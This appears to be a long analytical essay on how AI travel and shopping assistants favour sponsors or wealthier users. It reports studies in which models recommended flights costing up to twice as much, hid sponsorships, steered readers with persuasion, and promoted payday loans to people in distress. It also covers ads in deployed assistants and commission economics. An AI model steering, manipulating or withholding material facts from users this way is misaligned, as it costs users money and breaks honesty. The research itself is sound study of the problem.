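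The request for the cheapest flight is a better test of disobedience. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. All users had the same flights available, so the recommendations to wealthy users averaged at least $208 more than necessary. The gap between wealthy and poor users was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8.

An agent can obey a request for the "cheapest" flight without ignoring the user's wealth, as long as it treats the request as evidence of what the user would pay. Suppose a nonstop flight costs $150 more than a flight with a stop. Some travellers would pay $200 to avoid the stop, and the rest would pay only $50. The agent estimates that 70 percent of wealthy users and 20 percent of poor ones are in the first group, and that travellers in that group ask for the "cheapest" flight 5 percent of the time, while the others do so 60 percent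 of the time. By Bayes' rule, a user who asks for the "cheapest" flight has about a 16 percent chance of being in the first group if wealthy and a 2 percent chance if poor, so the agent should book the flight with a stop in both cases.

| User | Request | Chance they would pay $200 | Average worth of avoiding the stop | Better recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | Neutral | 70% | $155 | Nonstop |
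| Poor | Neutral | 20% | $80 | One stop |
| Wealthy | "Cheapest" | 16% | $74 | One stop |
| Poor | "Cheapest" | 2% | $53 | One stop |

When a request is neutral and the agent doesn't ask for a preference, its best recommendations to wealthy and poor users differ by $150, though they will be wrong for 30 percent of the wealthy users and 20 percent of the poor ones. Once the user says "cheapest", the agent should recommend the flight with a stop to both groups, and the gap disappears. An agent would keep recommending the nonstop only if it gave that word very little weight or the user's wealth a great deal.

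Travellers who ask for the "cheapest" option may have unstated preferences, such as not wanting to spend a night in an airport. Poor travellers dislike that too, so it can't explain why the recommendations differed so much. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agents may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone of the user's means, but they did not test this explanation.

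How much money a user would lose depends on how the flight is chosen. The experiment recorded the average price of five recommended flights, not a purchase, so a gap of $20 could mean that one of the five cost $100 more. A traveller who reads all five can pick the cheapest, but an assistant that books its first choice may not. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Each user would also see only their own list, so they couldn't find out that someone else had been shown cheaper flights for the same request.

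### Price limits and hidden data

Setting a price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. When the request was for a flight "under $200", the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. This is partly because the cheapest flight was $91, so an agent that obeyed the limit couldn't produce a gap of more than about $109, however much the user's wealth influenced it. A limit is still useful to someone who knows roughly what a flight should cost, but if it is set too high, the agent can spend more than the user wanted.

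Priyanshu and colleagues also hid one part of the profile at a time. The table gives the gap in dollars for five of the models, with insurance priced by the month.

| Model | Flights: full profile | Flights: finances hidden | Flights: job hidden | Insurance: full profile | Insurance: finances hidden | Insurance: job hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 284 | −9 | 317 |
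| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 17 | 197 | 217 | −3 | 246 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 191 | −1 | 210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 122 | −14 | 171 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | −2 | 25 | 56 | −7 | 77 |

Hiding the user's finances nearly eliminated the gap, while hiding their job made it larger for all five of these models. GPT-5.5 had the largest proportional increase on insurance among the models that the researchers highlight, 40 percent, from $122 to $171. (They once give the second figure as $151, but their full results and the 40 percent both point to $171.)

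The first of these results is weaker evidence about privacy settings than it seems. The 32 users covered every combination, so a wealthy user was no more likely than a poor one to have a senior job or live in an expensive neighbourhood. With finances hidden, the other details couldn't help the agent tell the two groups apart, so the gap had to fall to about zero however the agent used them. Real people's incomes, jobs and addresses tend to go together. An agent that couldn't see a user's bank balance could still make a good guess from their job title, and some of the gap would probably remain.

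The design may also explain why hiding the job increased the gap. Half of the wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs, which would have made them look less wealthy to the agent, and hiding the job removed that evidence. For a real executive with a large portfolio, whose job already matches their finances, hiding the job might make little difference.

The synthetic users were also more sharply divided than real ones, since each was either rich or in trouble. The results leave out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and category, all from Gemini models, because the agents too often invented options that weren't on the list. Every trial was a single request with no chance for the user to reply, so the experiment can't show how much the gap would have shrunk if the agent had asked whether the traveller minded a stop.

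## Assistants instructed to favour a sponsor

The agents that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy travellers had no sponsor, but a business that deploys an assistant can tell it to favour one. The business puts the instruction in the system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before each conversation and that users normally never see. If a user wants something that conflicts with the instruction, the model has to put either the user or the business first.

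### How developers rank a business and its users

Developers publish rules for these conflicts. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. It compares an operator to an employer whom an employee trusts within limits. It says Claude should follow a puzzling instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. Under either document, an operator can give the assistant a persona, restrict it to certain tasks and have it decline certain questions.

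The two documents differ more in how they protect the user. The constitution lists protections that no operator can remove. Claude must tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and must point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It must not manipulate users against their interests or help an operator break consumer protection law at their expense. The Model Spec relies more on its levels of authority. It forbids misleading users, including by leaving out facts that would change their understanding, but explicit instructions can override that rule within the limits set by OpenAI's top-level rules.

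OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out favouritism towards themselves. The Model Spec bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, and the constitution gives Anthropic's interests no special weight in Claude's advice. Neither rule covers a booking site that tells its assistant to favour a paying airline. Such an instruction could have a legitimate business reason, so a lot depends on what the assistant tells the user or leaves out.

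Researchers have also proposed training models to give the system prompt priority over what users write. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, think that a sponsor's instruction works because of this priority.

### Whether obedience is disloyalty

An assistant that books a worse flight because the operator earns a commission has *w* above zero in the choice rule, so it is unfaithful to the user, though it may be faithful to the operator. A shoe shop clerk who recommends the shop's own brand is in the same position, but few customers would call the clerk disloyal, because they know who pays the clerk's wages. They would object if a travel agent they had hired did the same. Whether it is fair to call an assistant disloyal therefore depends largely on whom the user has reason to think it works for.

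*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes "platform agents", which follow the business logic of the companies that control them, from "agent advocates", which serve users and are independent of platforms. It predicts that the first successful agents will be platform agents by default. *AI agent agency* adds that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an agent, so it has competing obligations before anyone uses it. On that view, it is a little unfair to blame the model for following one company's training and another's instructions, although the user's loss is the same whoever is to blame.

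The role assigned to an AI assistant may itself affect its recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports that Wadi and Ma varied the party for whom an AI shopping agent was supposed to act. According to the subtitle of their 2026 paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, role assignment induces a sponsorship bias in the models' recommendations.

### A flight at twice the price

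In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models on a simulated booking site. A user wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the assistant sees two economy flights with similar schedules. One costs $500 to $699, while the other, on an airline that sponsors the site, costs $1,200 to $1,500. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

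The system prompt included a request to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, but no order to recommend them. Two other wordings, one about guiding customers towards the sponsors and one citing company guidelines, produced similar results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the models that the paper singles out, the average was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70 percent for Qwen-3 Next, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. (The paper describes the sponsored flight as nearly twice as expensive, but the listed prices make it between 1.7 and 3 times as expensive.)

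Some of these averages combine very different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking, which implies a rate of about 55 percent without it. Across the models, reasoning tended to lower the rate of sponsored recommendations for poorer users, though not significantly overall, but raised it by 17.5 percentage points for richer users.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64.1 percent of the time and to poorer users 48.6 percent of the time. The two groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as in wealth. The richer users, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, were going to a concert or on holiday. The poorer users, who included warehouse and fast food workers, were dealing with urgent problems such as a relative's care falling through. Wu and colleagues named sponsors in every version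 of their system prompt, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of sponsorship from the tendency that Priyanshu and colleagues found in agents with no sponsor.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, objects that the researchers treat the cheapest flight as the best one, although a traveller may prefer a better airline. The random choice of sponsors largely answers this objection, because the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one. The post also argues that the models merely followed instructions, which is usually what people want from them, and that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its ordinary users. The post is right about ordinary users, because the experiment shows what a business could get a model to do but did not measure how many businesses do it.

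### Following the instruction or the money

The models' very different responses to the same sentence make it harder to accept that they merely followed instructions. Wu and colleagues added a second instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking recommended it much less often whether the instruction put the customer first, put the company first or weighed them equally.

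To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues told them the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted this formula:

> log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*W* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *W* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. *β* is the weight the model gives to how much the extra cost would hurt this user, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the company's earnings. Most models had a clearly positive *β*, while *γ* was often close to zero. On a common scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a *β* of 2.57 and a *γ* of 0.01.

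Maier and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of trials in which it recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The model recommended the sponsor's flight about equally often at commission rates of 1 percent and 20 percent, although on a $1,350 ticket the company earns $13.50 at the lower rate and $270 at the higher one. It seems to give the flight a fixed bonus for appearing in the system prompt, regardless of the commission. This looks more like following an instruction than trying to increase the company's revenue.

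An assistant that adds a fixed bonus can cause the user a larger loss, because the earlier limit on losses from disloyalty, *w* times the commission, doesn't apply to it. It can have a user pay $750 more for a flight so that the business earns $13.50.

When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4 percent of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3 percent of the time. The models that did this were mostly weaker ones. Such a recommendation helps neither the user nor the sponsor, because the user can't buy the ticket.

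### Mentioning the sponsor and hiding the sponsorship

In a second experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the assistant mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, how it described that flight. The ranges below cover richer and poorer users, and replies with and without reasoning where the researchers tested both. The last three columns count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

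| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out its price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56–90% | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 31–99% | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |

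(For Claude, the text of the paper gives lower rates of mentioning the flight, 28 percent for poorer users and 50 percent for richer ones.)

Mentioning an alternative can help the user, but the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. Of the five assistants, Grok promoted it most persistently and was the most likely to say that the airline was a sponsor. Claude hardly ever praised the sponsored flight, but it almost never explained why it had mentioned it. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stops, but a user who doesn't know that an airline pays the site can't discount the suggestion, even if it is accurate.

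The disclosure figures are less certain than the others because an AI judge, GPT-4o, decided what counted as disclosure. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from open models. Two judges found undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, and the other found it in 5 percent. These percentages include replies that never mentioned the sponsored flight. The judges agreed much more closely on whether the assistant had mentioned the flight.

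### Payday loans

In a third experiment, the operator's system prompt told a general assistant to promote certain sponsors when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the sponsors sold homework help and the user asked for help with a maths problem. All ten models tested tried to solve the problem themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast then mentioned a sponsor in 47 percent of its replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25 percent, while GPT-5.1 never did.

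In the other version, the sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer payday loans, a very expensive form of short-term credit. One user was a few hundred dollars short on rent, another couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, and a third had gambled away their life savings. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1 percent of its replies. The other nine models did so at least 60 percent of the time, including GPT-5.1, which had left out the homework services.

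The prompt left the models to judge whether a loan would help, so they were not simply following an instruction to recommend one. One could argue that an expensive loan is better than no insulin, but it is difficult to make the same case for lending to someone who has just gambled away everything they had.

Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. The ten open models they tested promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs. But they counted any reply that contained the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2 percent. Even if none of the 30 was a warning, the sample is so small that the overcount could be nearly 10 percent, though that would still leave a very high rate.

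### What happens when the user objects

Maier and colleagues repeated the first flight experiment with ten new open models and two models from the original test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models still often recommended the sponsored flight, but less often than in the original test. Only 3 of the 12 recommended it more than half the time, and individual rates ranged from 17 to 81 percent. The open models averaged 46.9 percent when GPT-4o judged the replies, but 65 and 71 percent when two other models judged the same replies.

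They also claim that their value of *α* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. But the two numbers appear to be on different scales. The original seems to be a probability, since Claude Opus 4.5 has a value of zero and never recommended the sponsored flight in that test. The later value is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69 percent.

The more useful part of the replication tests what users can do for themselves. Maier and colleagues added one short request to the user's message and changed nothing else.

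| Added to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended: ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended: two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

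The paper's title credits the table, but the request that included it also had an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. For the open models, that instruction alone had brought the rate down to 2.4 percent. Nobody tested the table without the instruction, so the table's own effect is unknown. As with the price limits in the last section, stating the preference that the original request left out seems to help most.

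It is more surprising that most of the models complied when asked to disregard the operator's instruction, because doing so put the lower-ranked party first. GPT-OSS-120B resisted the most, at 13 percent, which Maier and colleagues attribute to its strong instruction-following. In practice, the operator's priority over the user was weak for this kind of instruction. The sponsor benefited mainly from users who didn't object, and users who can't see the system prompt have no particular reason to object.

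Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask such questions would be far cheaper than retraining every assistant, and they expect price comparison sites to limit what sponsored assistants can charge. They don't think either remedy would help someone who needs rent money within days. They did not test the added requests on the loan prompts.

### How often people follow a persuasive chatbot

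Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how people respond to models' recommendations. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored". Readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

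One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, running on one of five leading models, that displayed its suggestions in a row with the sponsored book first. For one of these groups, the chatbot described all the books neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told it to persuade readers to choose a sponsored book. Some readers in those three groups got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and for others the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

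| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Most readers noticed no bias and so scored zero. In the group with an unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 22.3 percent reported any bias, but 80.1 percent of the books those readers named were sponsored.

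The neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search page, so conversation alone added little. The persuasion made the difference, and it rarely involved outright lies. The chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. It also attached caveats to the rivals or described them flatly, and Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored choices were more closely associated with these tactics than with praise for the sponsored book. They didn't assign the tactics at random, so this is a correlation. When asked to be covert, the chatbot toned down some of the tactics, which lost the sponsor about 20 points but roughly halved the detection score.

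It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Each reader could swap the chosen book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test is weak evidence of how much they wanted the book. Readers also couldn't compare it with the book they would otherwise have chosen. The sponsored books were picked at random from a catalogue based on lists of readers' favourites, so a reader who followed the chatbot may well have got something just as good, whereas a traveller who pays twice as much for a similar flight is worse off.

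When the researchers explained the experiment and let people choose again, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. Some people evidently minded the persuasion, but most kept to their decision.

### What a label can do

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 percent interval, based on the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also ran the labelled group in February 2026 and the unlabelled group in January, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a single experiment.

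Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half the readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance. The label disclosed that a book had a sponsor, but not that the caveats about the other books came from the same instruction. The chatbot occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Similarly, in the earlier example of the airline screens, disclosure alone could not give the traveller an honest display.

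The evidence covers only one kind of label, on cheap books, in a single session. People might learn to discount a chatbot they use every week, or they might come to trust it more. Software reacts differently from people, since a "Sponsored" tag made the shopping agents in the mock shop slightly less likely to choose a product. Allouah and colleagues suggest that AI shoppers could make some of the traditional ways platforms earn money ineffective. This would be less of a problem for a platform whose own chatbot gives the advice.

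### Keeping the sponsor out of the recommendation

Since labels did so little, Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of the system that recommends products from the part that earns money. Li's small simulation points to a gap in this approach. In the simulation, the sponsor can influence only the question that one model asks the simulated user. A second model, which doesn't know who the sponsor is, recommends a product based on the answer.

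Suppose two pairs of headphones are scored out of 10 on three attributes, of which the second is comfort and the third is battery life. Pair A scores 9, 4 and 6. Pair B, the sponsor's product, scores 4, 10 and 6 and is slightly more expensive. The first model asks the user, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The question omits the first attribute, where A is far better. A user who cares mostly about that attribute, but more about comfort than about battery life, will truthfully answer "comfort". The second model then recommends B, which is worth 0.525 to this user on Li's scale, although A is worth 0.760.

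In 40 test cases, the second model chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after a neutral question and 70 percent of the time after a one-sided one. The one-sided question left the simulated user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The second model was loyal throughout (*w* = 0) but relied on evidence collected by a disloyal first model, which is informational capture within a single product. Asking the user a question usually remedies an incomplete instruction, but here it allowed the sponsor to influence the choice.

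An auditor who checks only whether the recommendation fits the conversation would miss this. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the one-sided conversations, and it rated the final answer consistent with the visible evidence in all of them, although 5 of the recommendations were clearly worse for the user than the best option. But in all 20, the judge also flagged that the question had left out an important trade-off.

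The first model asked one-sided questions only because its instructions specified what to omit. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from one product and that it should stay helpful, it still asked balanced questions in 39 of 40 cases, and the choices did not change. Li used one model to write the questions and one simple template for the products, so other models might be more affected by the same instruction. Wu and colleagues gave a similarly mild cue, and most of their models followed it, but those models were choosing the flight themselves.

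## Advertising and commissions in deployed assistants

The sponsors in those experiments existed only in the researchers' instructions, but companies now pay to reach people through AI assistants, mostly by buying advertisements next to answers or paying a commission when an assistant's suggestion leads to a sale. A commission is closer to the payment *p*(*a*) in the choice rule because it rewards the assistant's developer for the choice itself, whereas the user still decides whether to click on an advertisement.

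### Advertisements next to the answer

OpenAI announced plans for ads in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and began testing them in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan see them. By August, the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Maier and colleagues cite a report that the ads were earning about $100 million a year within six weeks of launch.

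OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has interacted with, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but don't see the chats. During the test, OpenAI shows no ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

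OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", in effect a promise that *w* is zero. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, the company had given the same assurance in January, after reports that its models could give priority to sponsored content. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the response, separate from its text. That supports OpenAI's claim about the layout, but the answers might still differ if the company sold no ads. OpenAI also reports that ads have not affected its measures of consumer trust, though users who couldn't detect an influence would presumably keep trusting the answers.

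Advertising could affect answers even if no advertiser paid for a particular one. Ads can appear in conversations about cooking but not in those about depression, so a company that trained its model to earn revenue would have a reason to favour conversations about shopping. Advertising would then influence answers through the inherited defaults, *d*. The Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue should prevent this if OpenAI's training follows it.

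*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles companies' official positions as of May 2026. Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It takes these ads from advertisers' existing campaigns and ranks them with its existing auction systems. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its separate chatbot app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers and adds a short text explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly documents an auction for places in the generated text itself.

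Anthropic has said Claude will remain free of ads. Qiu and Mei say this commitment rules out sponsored links next to conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements the user didn't ask for. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic thinks advertising is out of place in conversations that may involve sensitive topics or extended reasoning. The commitment is voluntary and may not protect someone who uses Claude through another company's product. In the flight experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recommended the sponsored flight when the operator's system prompt named sponsors.

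### A commission next to the product

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, lets AI agents search a catalogue of products from its merchants and others. Shopify (2026) announced in the spring that it would pay developers through "promoted placements". In late October, the programme was still a preview for developers invited from a waiting list. The terms below come from Shopify's developer guide, *Earn with promoted placements*, and may change.

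When an agent searches the catalogue, the result for each promoted product includes its commission rate. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that the rate appears alongside the product's price, rating and review count. Shopify pays the developer a base rate of 0.3 percent of the purchase. A store can add to that through Shopify's advertising programme, and the guide shows a product with a total rate of 1.5 percent.

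Suppose two pairs of running shoes cost $200 each, one with a commission at the base rate and the other at 1.5 percent. The developer earns $0.60 on the first pair and $3.00 on the second. If its assistant counts the commission at full weight (*w* = 1), it will recommend the second pair only if that pair is worth at most $2.40 less to the user than the first. A loss that small would hardly be worth the user's time to check. But over 100,000 such orders, the difference in commissions comes to $240,000, which could easily justify paying engineers to adjust the assistant.

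In that case, the users' total loss would also be at most $240,000. It could be much larger if the developer gave users' losses less weight. If the second pair were worth $15 less to each user, an assistant that always chose it would cost users $1.5 million and earn the developer the same $240,000.

The base rate resembles the airlines' standard commission, since it applies to every eligible item and gives the developer little reason to prefer one Shopify merchant to another at the same price. It does give the developer a reason to prefer Shopify merchants to other merchants, whose products earn it nothing. The extra a store pays is more like an override, because it rewards the developer for selling that store's products.

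Commissions may also affect where the user buys. Shopify pays the extra commission only if the user completes the purchase in Shop, its own app and website. If the agent starts the purchase through Shopify's checkout tools, the developer gets only 0.3 percent, even if the product's record shows 1.5 percent. The developer therefore earns $2.40 more on the $200 shoes by sending the user to Shop, although the user might prefer to buy elsewhere.

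Shopify takes back the commission if the user returns the order, so a developer has some reason to avoid products that people will send back. This policy doesn't protect a user who keeps a pair of shoes because they never saw a better pair.

Search Engine Journal notes that Shopify doesn't say whether a higher commission moves a product up the list. If it does, an assistant that ignores commissions could still favour the product because of its position, which influenced the models in the ACES shop. Showing an assistant the commission may have little effect unless the developer tells the assistant to use it, since GPT-3.5 Turbo barely responded to the commission rate in the flight tests.

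### Advertisements inside the assistant's tools

An assistant can also receive ads from the tools it uses. Many assistants call outside services, such as product searches, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues checked public MCP servers for ads. Of the 101,363 servers that responded and listed their tools, 579 (0.57 percent) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads in response to test queries.

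The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound, partly because they couldn't test servers that require a login. The figures also don't account for how often people use each server, and one popular shopping tool could deliver more ads than hundreds of rarely used tools.

The companies running the tools inserted about half of the ads themselves, and for most of the rest the researchers couldn't tell who had inserted them. Affiliate links, which earn a commission on a product that might have appeared anyway, were much more common than added sponsored items, of which the researchers found only 197, on nine servers. Sponsored items are more likely than affiliate links to change which products the assistant sees and in what order.

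Only 9.3 percent of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2 percent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination. The ads changed considerably when a query on the same topic included an intention to buy, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

Even a clear label reaches the user only if the model repeats it. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard field for every paid result, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes. Shopify has a similar field for commissions but leaves it to developers to tell the user about them.

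When an assistant uses a tool that returns paid results, the payment goes to the company running the tool, so the company behind the assistant may gain nothing. Even a loyal assistant can pass on a paid result if nothing marks it as paid, which is a form of informational capture.

### Several parties paying one agent

A single assistant may earn money from users, advertisers and merchants. Stocker and Lehr call an assistant that puts its shadow principals first a "double agent". In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer calls the advertiser a second customer and "the one with the real money".

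Economists call this situation common agency, meaning that several principals compete to influence one agent's decision. Suppose an assistant has to recommend one of two mattresses. Mattress A is worth $50 more to the user than mattress B. The seller of A would make a $30 profit on the sale, and the seller of B would make $40. A is the better choice overall because the user's extra $50 plus the seller's $30 is more than the $40 profit on B.

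But the user pays the assistant the same monthly fee whichever mattress it recommends, so only the sellers' payments depend on the choice. The seller of A can offer at most $30, so the seller of B can win by offering slightly more. If the assistant recommends whichever mattress earns it more, it recommends B and the user loses $50. The user would have outbid both sellers if they could have paid for a recommendation of A, but few people would want to bid against advertisers for their own assistant's advice.

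The outside parties can exploit an assistant without coordinating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) considers a market where a shopping platform arranges the products and sellers write the descriptions. If many buyers use an AI system with the same predictable biases, the platform and the sellers each profit from exploiting those biases, whatever the others do. This weakens the incentive a platform normally has to serve buyers honestly.

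### Competition through commissions

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, studied a version of this problem in which the agent gives advice. Two firms sell rival products, such as investment plans, and can reach the customer only through an adviser. The adviser has private information about which product suits the customer better. The adviser earns a commission on the sale but suffers a loss, *s*, if the customer buys the less suitable product. That loss might come from a fine, lost future business or professional standards.

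Let *q* be the adviser's estimate of the probability that product A is the more suitable one, and let *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ be the commissions on A and B. Recommending A is worth *t*ₐ − (1 − *q*)*s* to the adviser, and recommending B is worth *t*ᵦ − *qs*. The adviser therefore recommends A when

> *q* ≥ 1/2 − (*t*ₐ − *t*ᵦ)/(2*s*)

Only the difference between the commissions biases the advice. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011) explains that two commissions of $10,000 leave the advice as balanced as two of $1,000.

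If both products cost the same to supply, the firms' efforts to steer the adviser balance out and each customer gets the product the adviser thinks more suitable. If A is cheaper to supply, its seller can afford a higher commission and wins some customers whom B would have suited slightly better. Inderst and Ottaviani consider this efficient up to a point, because the cost saving outweighs the loss in fit. Efficiency here includes the firms' costs, so an efficient outcome doesn't necessarily leave the customer better off.

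Disclosing commissions can help or harm, depending on how much the adviser cares about suitability. A firm that pays a hidden commission can raise it and sell more without lowering its price. If customers can see the commission, they realise that a higher one makes the recommendation a less reliable guide to suitability, and they will pay less for the product. Both firms therefore cut their commissions, but the cheaper firm cuts by more and loses sales. This is harmful when the adviser cares a lot about suitability, because the cheaper firm was already selling too little. It helps when the adviser cares little, because the cheaper firm was selling too much. Disclosure can also weaken the adviser's incentive to become better informed.

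In this model, disclosure means telling customers how large the commission is. Shopify suggests that developers tell users "We may earn a commission on purchases" and label the promoted products. Users still couldn't tell which of two promoted products carries the higher commission, so merchants would have little reason to cut their commissions. The model also assumes that customers allow for the adviser's incentives when they hear a recommendation. Real users may not, since most readers in the e-book experiment noticed no bias.

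### What reputation can discipline

For an assistant's developer, *s* depends largely on what users can find out. They will notice shoes that fall apart, and they may come across a lower price. They are much less likely to notice a better product that the assistant passed over. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. An assistant's recommendation can be a credence good even when the product isn't, because a user can judge the shoes without knowing whether they were the best pair available.

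Suppose 40 percent of users who are recommended the wrong product find out, and those who find out stop using the assistant. If each lost user costs the developer $60 in future profit, *s* is $24. The table is based on the running shoe commissions, $3.00 for A and $0.60 for B, and on the assumption that *q* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Users who discover a wrong recommendation | *s* | Lowest *q* at which the assistant recommends A | Recommendations that go to A | Users who get the more suitable product |
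|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $24.00 | 0.45 | 55% | 74.8% |
| 10% | $6.00 | 0.30 | 70% | 71.0% |
| 4% | $2.40 | 0 | 100% | 50.0% |

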